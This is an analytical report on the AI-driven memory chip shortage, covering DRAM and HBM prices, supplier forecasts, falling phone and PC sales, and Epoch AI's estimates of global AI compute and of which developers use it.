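Memory makers keep predicting a later end to the shortage. In October 2025, SK hynix expected HBM to stay tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later it was talking about a general memory shortage until 2030. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron CEO says memory supply gets even tighter in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, has said supply will be even tighter in those two years than in 2026. Micron gives no date for the end of the shortage and says it does "not have line of sight" to one. Samsung predicts that AI demand will far exceed supply in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

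The supply side of these forecasts is fairly easy to believe for 2027, because any new plant that opens by then must already be well under way, but the demand side is much less certain. 董 reports that SK hynix's finance chief expects the big cloud companies' capital spending to grow by more than 60% in 2027, and the market for AI data centres to grow 40% a year until 2030. Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for the four hyperscalers implies growth of only about 37% in 2027. The two forecasts may cover different companies, but SK hynix is clearly assuming very strong growth in its customers' spending.

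A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that buyers in 2026 want 20% more memory than the makers can supply, and that supply grows by 22% a year:

| Annual growth in demand | Demand compared with supply, 2027 | Demand compared with supply, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108% | 98% |
| 20% | 118% | 116% |
| 30% | 128% | 136% |

With 10% demand growth the shortage is over in 2028, and with 30% it is much worse. The starting gap of 20% is a guess, and in practice high prices also discourage some buyers. SK hynix says HBM customers want more than twice what it can supply. If the gap were that large for all memory, even 10% demand growth would leave a severe shortage in 2028.

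Customers who expect memory chips to be rationed often ask for more than they need, or place the same order with two suppliers, then cancel the extra orders when supply improves. SK hynix says the demand it is negotiating comes from specific purchasing plans. Deposits do make it expensive to exaggerate, but only for customers who have signed contracts.

SK hynix and Micron also gain from the belief that memory will stay scarce. Buyers will accept five-year contracts at today's prices if they expect shortages until 2030, but will wait if they expect a glut in 2028. The forecasts may still be right, and predicting endless shortage also hurts the makers by encouraging rivals to build more capacity.

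### What could end it sooner

The strongest reason to expect the shortage to end earlier is that memory makers have often overbuilt before. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, thinks boom and bust is giving way to a steadier, contract-based business, at least for now. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, points to the risk of overcapacity. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron all have plants starting up between early 2027 and the end of 2028, the kind of timing that caused earlier gluts.

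SK hynix says this time is different because it is building for confirmed demand, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. It is putting up the shells of its new plants early, but it will open their clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. A shell costs far less than a full factory, so this is a sensible way to limit the damage from a bad forecast. But it can't remove capacity that is already running, and it doesn't restrain Samsung or Micron.

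Memory prices could fall a long way before makers had to cut production. SK hynix's costs are about 20% of its revenue at its present margin. If its prices halved and its costs stayed the same, its operating margin would still be about 60%. AI developers could therefore get much cheaper memory while the makers remained highly profitable, unlike in 2023.

A fall in AI orders would end the shortage fastest. CSIS cites a projection that data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory in 2026. If they bought a fifth less, total demand would fall by 14%, and a year of normal supply growth would widen the surplus. OpenAI is an obvious risk because its reported agreements are for "up to" 900,000 wafers a month, so it could buy much less. The agreements also date from 2025, before it missed its latest revenue goal. Other developers might buy the memory instead, unless the same slump had hit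 them too.

Chinese competition will probably matter less for AI chips. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, applied in December 2025 to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4 billion) by selling shares in Shanghai. Shortages elsewhere have made it easier for CXMT to win customers who would normally prefer Korean or American memory.

CXMT's small size limits how much it can add to memory supply soon. The big three make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, so if all the other makers together doubled their output in a year, they would add less than 10% to world supply. That is under half of the industry growth Micron expects in 2027, and that forecast presumably already includes some Chinese expansion. CXMT also can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and it has much less experience with HBM than the big three.

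CXMT could still help indirectly. If Chinese phone and PC makers bought more from it, the big three could use some of the wafers that now go into phone and PC memory for data centres instead. CXMT could also supply Huawei with the HBM that American rules stop Samsung and SK hynix from selling to it. Over five years the effect could be large, especially if the Chinese government were willing to finance plants that lost money.

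### Whether the makers are holding back

Some buyers suspect that makers are keeping memory scarce on purpose. Han (2026) reported in October, in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, that manufacturers "continue to restrict shipments". Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters.

That seems unlikely to be true of total output, because a day later SK hynix predicted that its DRAM shipments would rise by around 25% in the fourth quarter. Han's sources may have meant the supply left for smaller buyers after hyperscalers and other contract customers had taken theirs. Micron has been shifting memory towards those larger customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, Micron's client business was its only unit to ship less memory in the quarter. Supply can therefore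 shrink for buyers outside AI while the industry's total output grows.

The suspicion is understandable, because in 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron cooperated with the investigation and escaped prosecution. In June 2026, American trade associations for carmakers, retailers and other industries asked the Trump administration to deal with the shortage. These groups want cheaper memory, which gives them a reason to present the shortage as a problem for the government, but they mainly complain that AI data centres are taking the supply.

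Makers could also restrain supply without any secret agreement. Each knows that building too much would make prices collapse for all three, as they did in 2023. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) to its shareholders for 2026, enough to pay for four or five new factories at the cost CSIS gives. Those factories couldn't produce memory in 2027, but they could open around 2030, when SK hynix still expects a shortage.

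SK hynix is also raising its investment sharply in 2027. It is filling its newest plant, M15X, as fast as it can, which a company holding back supply would be unlikely to do. So far, the evidence fits cautious building better than deliberate rationing. The two should be easier to tell apart in 2028, when the memory makers will have more finished factory shells. If they leave those shells without machines while prices are still very high, caution about demand will be a much weaker explanation.

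## Phones, PCs and graphics cards: what the shortage did to consumer hardware

Until new memory factories open, data centres can get much more memory only if other buyers use less. So far, the buyers using less have mainly been people who want a cheap phone or PC. Phone makers shipped 255.3 million phones between July and September 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier. That is the largest fall for any quarter on record, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by the market research firm IDC.

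### DRAM prices since early 2025

Prices began to rise in the first half of 2025, when memory makers were ending production of DDR4 and LPDDR4, older types of DRAM found in many cheap PCs and phones. The increases then spread to all ordinary DRAM, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. A basic one-gigabyte DDR4 chip for PCs reached $27.50 in October 2026, after 19 monthly increases in a row that began in April 2025 (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*).

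A two-gigabyte DDR5 memory chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. At $24 a gigabyte, DDR5 now costs less than the older DDR4, so makers of cheap devices that still use DDR4 pay more for the same capacity.

The steepest increases came in the winter. IBS Electronics' *Global DRAM Market Jumps 31% in Q3 2025* (2025) gives the forecast for the end of 2025, and I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* gives one for early 2026 by TrendForce, a firm that tracks memory prices. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) cover the later quarters:

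| Quarter | Rise in DRAM prices from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 45–55% (forecast) |
| January–March 2026 | 90–95% (forecast) |
| April–June 2026 | 47% |
| July–September 2026 | about 20% (calculated from revenue and shipments) |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) |

These increases multiply the price by about five up to September. TrendForce expects smaller rises in each quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, they would make ordinary DRAM 8–31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

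Most of these figures are contract prices, which large buyers agree with a memory maker for a period. The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery. In early November, spot prices were 30–50% higher, according to the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that makes memory modules. Team Group's contracts don't provide enough chips, so it buys the rest at spot prices (Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*).

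Spot prices rise faster in a shortage because makers supply their contract customers first. Suppose makers have 100 units of memory, contract customers take 90 and spot buyers want 15. The whole market is short by only about 5%, but the spot buyers are short by a third and have to outbid one another. TrendForce estimates that long-term agreements with a price ceiling now cover nearly half of memory purchases, so smaller buyers bear more of the price increases.

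### OpenAI's letters of intent

In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output by CSIS's estimate. Such letters usually don't oblige anyone to buy.

No order of that size has become public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since met about 50 Samsung executives, but TechRadar notes that neither company has reported a memory supply deal. OpenAI is also unlikely to be getting anything close to 900,000 wafers. IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's DRAM and flash capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). If OpenAI had 40% of the DRAM, very little of that half would be left for the hyperscalers, which buy far more hardware.

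The letters could still have raised prices by changing what other buyers expected. A PC maker that heard one customer might take 40% of supply had a good reason to order early. IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) describes PC and phone makers rushing to get ahead of price rises in late 2025. But by then prices had been rising for six months, and hyperscalers were also ordering more. The letters probably made the rush worse, though nobody has separated their effect from those other causes.

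### How much of the growth is price

DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments, measured in bits, rose by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint, another firm that tracks the memory market. These figures suggest that the average price per bit was about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

That calculation mixes two periods, because the 4% is growth since the previous quarter (钛媒体, *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%*, 2026). If shipments grew 10–20% over the full year, the average price rose about fourfold. Either way, nearly all the extra revenue came from higher prices. Flash storage prices rose by a similar amount. Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026) reports that flash revenue rose around 400% in a year while shipments rose 14%, which implies a price about 4.4 times as high.

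Counterpoint puts the average DRAM price at $1.90 a gigabit, or $15.20 a gigabyte. The table uses this price to estimate the cost of the memory in some typical devices, and assumes that a gigabyte cost about $3.70 one year earlier. Real costs vary with the type of memory and the contract.

| Device | Memory | Cost a year earlier | Cost now | Share of retail price now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 phone | 4 GB | $15 | $61 | 41% |
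| $500 laptop | 16 GB | $59 | $243 | 49% |
| $550 games console | 16 GB | $59 | $243 | 44% |
| $1,000 phone | 12 GB | $44 | $182 | 18% |

The maker of a $1,000 phone can raise the price by $140 and keep most of its customers. The maker of a $150 phone would have to raise the price by nearly a third, which many of its customers couldn't afford.

### Phones

IDC has repeatedly had to revise its forecasts for the phone market. In December 2025, its pessimistic case was a fall of up to 5% in 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*. Its main forecasts since then have been much worse:

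| Forecast made in | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | +1.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 | −1.1% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | about $585 | −12.6% |

The latest forecast for 2026 is slightly higher, but the phone market is not recovering. IDC reported in October that some brands were making extra phones because they expected parts to become scarcer in 2027. Those phones add to the 2026 total, but any left unsold will reduce orders in 2027. IDC now expects phone makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025.

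The memory shortage is the main cause of the forecast decline in smartphone sales, but IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) also blames the war between the United States and Iran for raising oil and transport costs. Supply, as well as price, can limit sales. In February, Cristiano Amon, the head of the phone chip designer Qualcomm, told investors that the availability of memory would determine the size of the phone market (China Daily, 2026).

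The cheapest phones are disappearing. Makers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, but shipments in that range fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). IDC had warned in February that these phones would become "permanently uneconomical" (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*).

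IDC also expects shipments of phones below $200 to fall, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). The fall of about 353 million is larger than the fall in the whole market, so IDC expects shipments of phones above $200 to grow by about 40 million. Some of these will be much the same phones at higher prices, since a $180 phone that now costs $220 counts as a phone above $200.

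The shortage hurts people in poorer countries most. Phones below $150 make up nearly 60% of the market in Africa and about 30% in India. In May, IDC expected 2026 phone shipments to fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 6.3% in North America. It thinks some people will keep their phones longer or buy used ones, and others may go back to simple phones without apps.

Apple has been least affected because it secured memory early and sells mostly expensive phones. IDC expects shipments in 2027 to fall by 2.8% for iPhones and 15.8% for Android phones. Samsung has gained market share too. Although it makes memory itself, its mobile and network division made an operating loss in the third quarter, while the company as a whole made a record profit.

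### PCs and Micron's exit from the shops

IDC expects PC makers to ship about 255 million machines in 2026, 13.9% fewer than in 2025. It forecasts a further fall of 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, which would be the lowest total since 2005. PC sales held up in early 2026 because manufacturers hurried to deliver machines before memory prices rose further. By the third quarter, shipments were about 20% lower than a year earlier.

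IDC expects average PC prices to rise by another 15.7% in 2027. It advises people to buy now, because some holiday offers still include laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500. At the current average price of memory, those 16 gigabytes would cost almost half as much as the whole laptop. The manufacturers probably bought the memory earlier or under favourable contracts, so the offers are unlikely to last.

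Manufacturers can also keep prices down by using less memory. In February, IDC predicted that a phone with 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage might give way to one with 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price, and that basic PCs would change similarly. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) confirms that buyers have been switching to smaller memory modules. Language models need a lot of memory, so cheaper PCs with less of it will rely more on data centres to run AI.

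In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory and storage to the public for almost 30 years, and stop shipping its products in February 2026. It said it wanted to supply its larger customers in faster-growing markets. Micron still sells memory to PC makers at an 88% margin, so it did not close Crucial because consumer memory was unprofitable. The closure mostly affects people who build or upgrade their own computers. They now depend more on companies such as Team Group, which have to buy their chips from the memory makers.

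### Graphics cards and consoles

Graphics cards and games consoles use GDDR, a type of DRAM designed for high bandwidth. The big three make it too, and they can use the same wafers for other memory. Gaming cards typically have 8–16 gigabytes, while Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a card for professional work and AI, has 96 gigabytes of the same GDDR7 memory as its latest gaming cards. That is enough for six 16-gigabyte gaming cards, and the professional card usually costs more than all six together. So Nvidia has a reason to prioritise professional cards when GDDR7 is scarce.

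Console makers have fewer options than phone makers. Developers design PlayStation 5 games for a console with 16 gigabytes of memory, so Sony can't sell a version with 12. It has to raise the price, accept less profit or make fewer consoles. Sony and Microsoft both raised their American console prices in 2025, but mostly before memory became much more expensive, so those increases are weak evidence of the shortage's effect.

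### How much memory AI could still take from consumers

On a podcast, Altman called it "quite terrible" that PCs hold such a large part of the world's scarce memory, according to TechRadar. After a backlash, he said people had taken his remarks out of context. Higher prices shift memory from consumers to AI whether or not anyone agrees with him. Cloud companies accept those prices to secure supply, other buyers have to match them, and prices rise until enough consumers give up on buying, which leaves more memory for AI.

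Server memory will bring in 56% of memory revenue in 2026, up from 37% in 2025, according to Counterpoint's figures in The Korea Times (2026). The other 44% includes both flash and DRAM for phones, PCs, cars, televisions and factory equipment.

A rough count of devices gives a lower estimate of the DRAM that goes into phones and PCs. Counterpoint's figures for DRAM revenue and average price imply that makers produce about 53 billion gigabytes a year. If the average phone in 2027 has 8 gigabytes and the average PC has 16, all the phones and PCs in IDC's forecast will need about 11 billion gigabytes, or a fifth of current output. Those averages are assumptions, but if both are a quarter too high or too low, the share is still between 16% and 27%.

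AI has already used much of the easiest part of this reserve. IDC expects annual sales to fall by 314 million phones and about 69 million PCs between 2025 and 2027. If each of those phones had 4 gigabytes of memory and each PC had 16, the drop would free about 2.4 billion gigabytes a year. Nomura forecasts 75,000 of Nvidia's Rubin racks for 2027, which would need about 4 billion gigabytes of low-power DRAM, the type used in phones. The memory freed by lower sales would cover only about 60% of that.

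The remaining phones below $200 contain less than a billion gigabytes of memory in total, so AI data centres can't get much more by pricing out the poorest buyers. Buyers of expensive phones and laptops are harder to outbid. If memory prices doubled again, a $1,000 phone would cost 18% more to make and sell, while the higher price of HBM and ordinary DRAM would add about 14% to the cost of Bernstein's Rubin data centre. Cloud companies may be more sensitive to memory prices than the 14% figure suggests, because TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory at 47% of their capital spending in 2026.

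If every phone and PC sold in 2027 had a quarter less memory, manufacturers would save about 2.8 billion gigabytes, more than they save through two years of falling sales. Many people would put up with a slower phone, but manufacturers can't keep making such cuts every year.

Turning this memory into HBM would be much harder. HBM needs about three times as many wafers per gigabyte, so the wafers behind the 11 billion gigabytes in phones and PCs would yield less than 4 billion gigabytes of HBM. That would still be enough for about 13 million Rubin chips, eight times Nomura's forecast for 2026. To build that many, memory makers would need more stacking equipment and clean-room space as well as the wafers, and TSMC would need more processor dies and packaging capacity.

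Makers have also had little financial reason to convert their factories to HBM, since it has been earning them less per wafer than ordinary DRAM. In the second quarter of 2026, ordinary DRAM prices jumped while HBM was cheaper than a year earlier, according to GamesBeat (2026). TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that the two sold for nearly the same price.

Much of the memory diverted from consumers goes into servers as ordinary DRAM. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese account of Counterpoint's report, says that HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year while DDR revenue rose 500%. Counterpoint attributes this partly to AI agents, which run programs and search files on CPUs. AI data centres used to have about four GPUs per CPU and now have about two. More DDR5 lets a data centre run more agents, but it can't replace the HBM that AI chips need.

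### Ways to ease the shortage

Device makers are looking for other suppliers. *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments* (Liang, 2026) cites reports that Apple and Samsung were considering memory from Chinese companies in the summer. Smaller Taiwanese makers are also selling more of the older types of memory that the big three are abandoning. Nanya's revenue rose by 60% in the third quarter, but higher prices could explain most of that, and its sales are only about 2% of the market.

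Flash storage may get cheaper before DRAM does. TrendForce expects makers to produce too much flash in 2027 and prices to fall from the second quarter (金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026)). That would make phones and laptops somewhat cheaper to build even if DRAM stayed expensive.

Governments can't do much quickly, because a factory they subsidised today would open after 2028. They could lower taxes on devices sooner. In February, IDC warned that new American tariffs of 10–15% would add to the cost of imported electronics. Removing the tariffs would make devices cheaper for Americans but would not increase the supply of memory, and higher American demand could raise memory prices elsewhere.

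IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, when memory makers will have more capacity, although servers will get much of it first. It forecasts that PC shipments will grow by 4.0% that year and phone shipments by 3.1%, which would still leave phone shipments below a billion. These forecasts deserve some caution, since in February IDC expected phone sales to start growing again in 2027.

A slump in AI would free up memory for PCs sooner. PCs and servers use the same kind of DDR5 chips, so chipmakers could redirect them without rebuilding a factory. But even then, IDC doesn't expect PC sales to rebound, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026). PC manufacturers have dropped many of their cheap models and would need time to bring them back, and people who had just paid a high price for a new computer would have little reason to replace it.

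## The world's stock of AI chips: how fast computing capacity is growing

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with about as much computing power as 20 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimated this total because chip designers don't publish enough figures to calculate it directly.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

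Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but usually not how many chips it sold. To estimate the number, Epoch AI splits the revenue between chip models, mostly using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. It estimates that a GB200 chip costs $33,000–42,000, so $10 billion of revenue could represent about 240,000 to 300,000 chips.

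Nvidia's shipment figures provide a check on this method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the model's estimate of total computing power was about 7% too low.

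The other designers disclose less. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and roughly what each chip costs, and relies on outside analysts for Huawei. It is least confident in its estimate for Amazon.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, while the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules for China, counts as about 0.15. The conversion doesn't account for memory, so it understates how much better recent chips are at running AI agents.

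Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges run from about a third below the central estimate to 50% above it. Mistakes in the code add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a bug that used higher Nvidia prices than intended for 2024 and 2025, which made the estimated number of chips too low. Growth rates are more reliable than totals, because they aren't affected by an error that is the same percentage every year.

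The count includes chips once they are ready to install, but it can be months before some are in use. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while sales are growing so fast.

### Why there are two growth rates

In *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. It also calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over three years, total capacity would grow 36-fold at 3.3-fold a year, but only 16-fold at 2.5-fold a year.

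Much of the difference comes from the period covered. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI fitted the 3.3-fold trend to quarterly sales too, so it includes 2023, when Nvidia's quarterly sales rose from about 77,000 H100-equivalents to 450,000 in a year.

The total stock of chips also responds slowly when sales growth falls. Suppose that chip buyers add one unit of compute in the first year and six in the second, and that additions then grow 2.5-fold a year:

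| Year | Added | Total stock | Growth in additions | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 6-fold | 7-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 2.5-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.5-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 93.8 | 153.3 | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |

The stock at first grows faster than additions do because it started small, but the two rates converge. The real figures look similar. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold growth for the latest year. Retired chips hardly matter, because everything added in the first two years of the table is only 12% of the stock in year four.

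Growth in sales may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips, because the data ended in July 2026, before Nvidia recorded any revenue from Rubin. Google's sales have since jumped. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was twice the computing capacity it shipped in the second quarter and nearly twice that of all the AI chips Nvidia sold in 2023.

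### Spending and compute per dollar

Compute grows because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70% in 2025, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing capacity added in 2025 was about 2.2 times that added in 2024 (1.7 × 1.3), somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7 times. The difference could come from other buyers, a larger share of spending going on chips, or errors in the count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* supports the 30% figure. It found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year, which implies 26% more performance per dollar each year.

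Expensive memory makes this improvement smaller. Nvidia's B300, for example, does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as the B200 but has roughly 100 gigabytes more HBM. Epoch AI calculates that the extra memory adds about $6,000, or 20%, to the price if HBM costs $15 a gigabyte and Nvidia earns its usual margin. A dollar spent on B300s therefore buys about a sixth less arithmetic than a dollar spent on B200s, although the extra memory lets each chip serve more users.

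A new generation of chips can more than make up for this. Estimates of the price of a GB300 rack range from $3 million to $4 million, or $17,000–22,000 per H100-equivalent. At Morgan Stanley's price of $7.8 million, a Vera Rubin rack costs about $12,400 per H100-equivalent. Memory and storage make up about a quarter of that price, so if they cost half as much, the same money would buy 14% more racks.

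The next table shows how a doubling of memory prices would affect annual growth in additions. It uses two estimates of memory's share of spending, 16% from Bernstein's breakdown of a Rubin site and 47% from TrendForce's estimate for cloud companies. The 37% growth in spending is roughly what a $1 trillion budget for the four hyperscalers in 2027 would imply.

| | Memory prices unchanged | Prices double, memory is 16% of spending | Prices double, memory is 47% of spending |
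|---|---|---|---|
| Change in compute per dollar | +30% | +12% | −12% |
| Growth if spending rises 70% | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Growth if spending rises 37% | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |

A doubling of memory prices is an extreme case, since TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM to become 8–31% more expensive during 2027. With a 20% rise, compute per dollar would still grow by 19–26%. Slower spending growth is therefore the bigger threat to compute growth in 2027, unless memory prices rise much more than TrendForce expects.

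By May 2026, renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, so a developer paying that price got about 23% less computing for the same money.

### Who uses the chips

The best-known AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
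| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go from delivery to use, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, and the five developers had 38% of them. If chips take six months, about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half.

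Some of the rest runs smaller developers' models, models that anyone can download, and AI for images, biology or robots. Google and Meta also use many of their chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents some of that half to other companies.

Leading developers can therefore increase their computing capacity faster than the world total grows by taking over capacity that others use now. OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 390,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX for the Colossus 1 data centre gave it about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of what it had in December 2025, and required no new chips.

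This can't continue for long. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates how long the remaining room would last if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled. The other two rows use the same method with different growth rates:

| Growth of the two developers | Growth of the world total | Share reaches 40% after | Share reaches 80% after |
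|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

The middle row now looks more realistic than Epoch AI's original example, because the world total is growing more slowly than it was in 2025. In that scenario, the two companies would have 80% of the world's AI compute by late 2028. Their share would probably reach its limit sooner, because Google and Meta own about a third of the total and need much of it themselves.

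After that, OpenAI and Anthropic could grow only about as fast as the industry. If chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, buyers would still have to roughly triple their spending annually to quadruple the computing capacity added worldwide. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $9.5 trillion in 2029, roughly 9% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

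Computing capacity would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. In the earlier example of a growing stock, buyers added 37.5 units in year four. If they spent the same amount in year five and each dollar bought 30% more, they would add 49 units and the stock would grow by 82%. With the same assumptions, it would grow by 59% in year six.

### Does building at a larger scale take longer?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in developers' compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Investors don't know how much money a far larger model will make, so they would rather increase spending about tenfold, see how the resulting products sell and then decide whether to continue. But each increase requires something slower to build:

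| Main obstacle | A developer's investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

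The wait grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would take it to $1 trillion around 2030. Longer waits would delay that to about 2035. Epoch AI was sure that waits grow with compute, but not by how much. When discussing uncertainty, it put the increase at eight months instead of a year, and thought it could be as little as four.

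So far, the predicted slowdown hasn't happened. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic's has been growing fourfold a year. Higher rental prices explain part of this growth, but the electrical capacity that OpenAI uses also tripled in 2025, and outside forecasters expected it to grow about as fast in 2026.

One reason is that investors agreed to lend much of the money for Anthropic's data centres before its revenue rose sharply. Builders have also been quick. Epoch AI reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the highest power at any single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

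Some large data centres show signs of delay, though. In late 2025, Epoch AI predicted that five American sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. By November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site and SpaceX's Colossus 2 had clearly done so, and OpenAI's Abilene site was at about that level. Meta's Prometheus was still at roughly 0.8 gigawatts six months after its predicted date, and no Microsoft site had reached one gigawatt either.

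The argument fits memory much better. Micron's first new Idaho plant will take almost five years from groundbreaking to its first wafers, about as long as the table gives for a new chip factory. No developer has $300 billion of compute yet, but the hyperscalers together spend far more than that every year, so the industry as a whole already has to wait for new factories.

### Electricity and construction

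AI chips also need buildings and a great deal of power. These are the largest operating AI data centres in Epoch AI's latest figures:

| Site | Main user | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 megawatts | 1.48 million |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 megawatts | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 megawatts | 0.77 million |
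| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 megawatts | 0.77 million |

Colossus 2 has slightly more computing power than all the AI chips that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023. It is uncertain whether Colossus 2 or New Carlisle is the largest AI data centre. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts. About one in five of these estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

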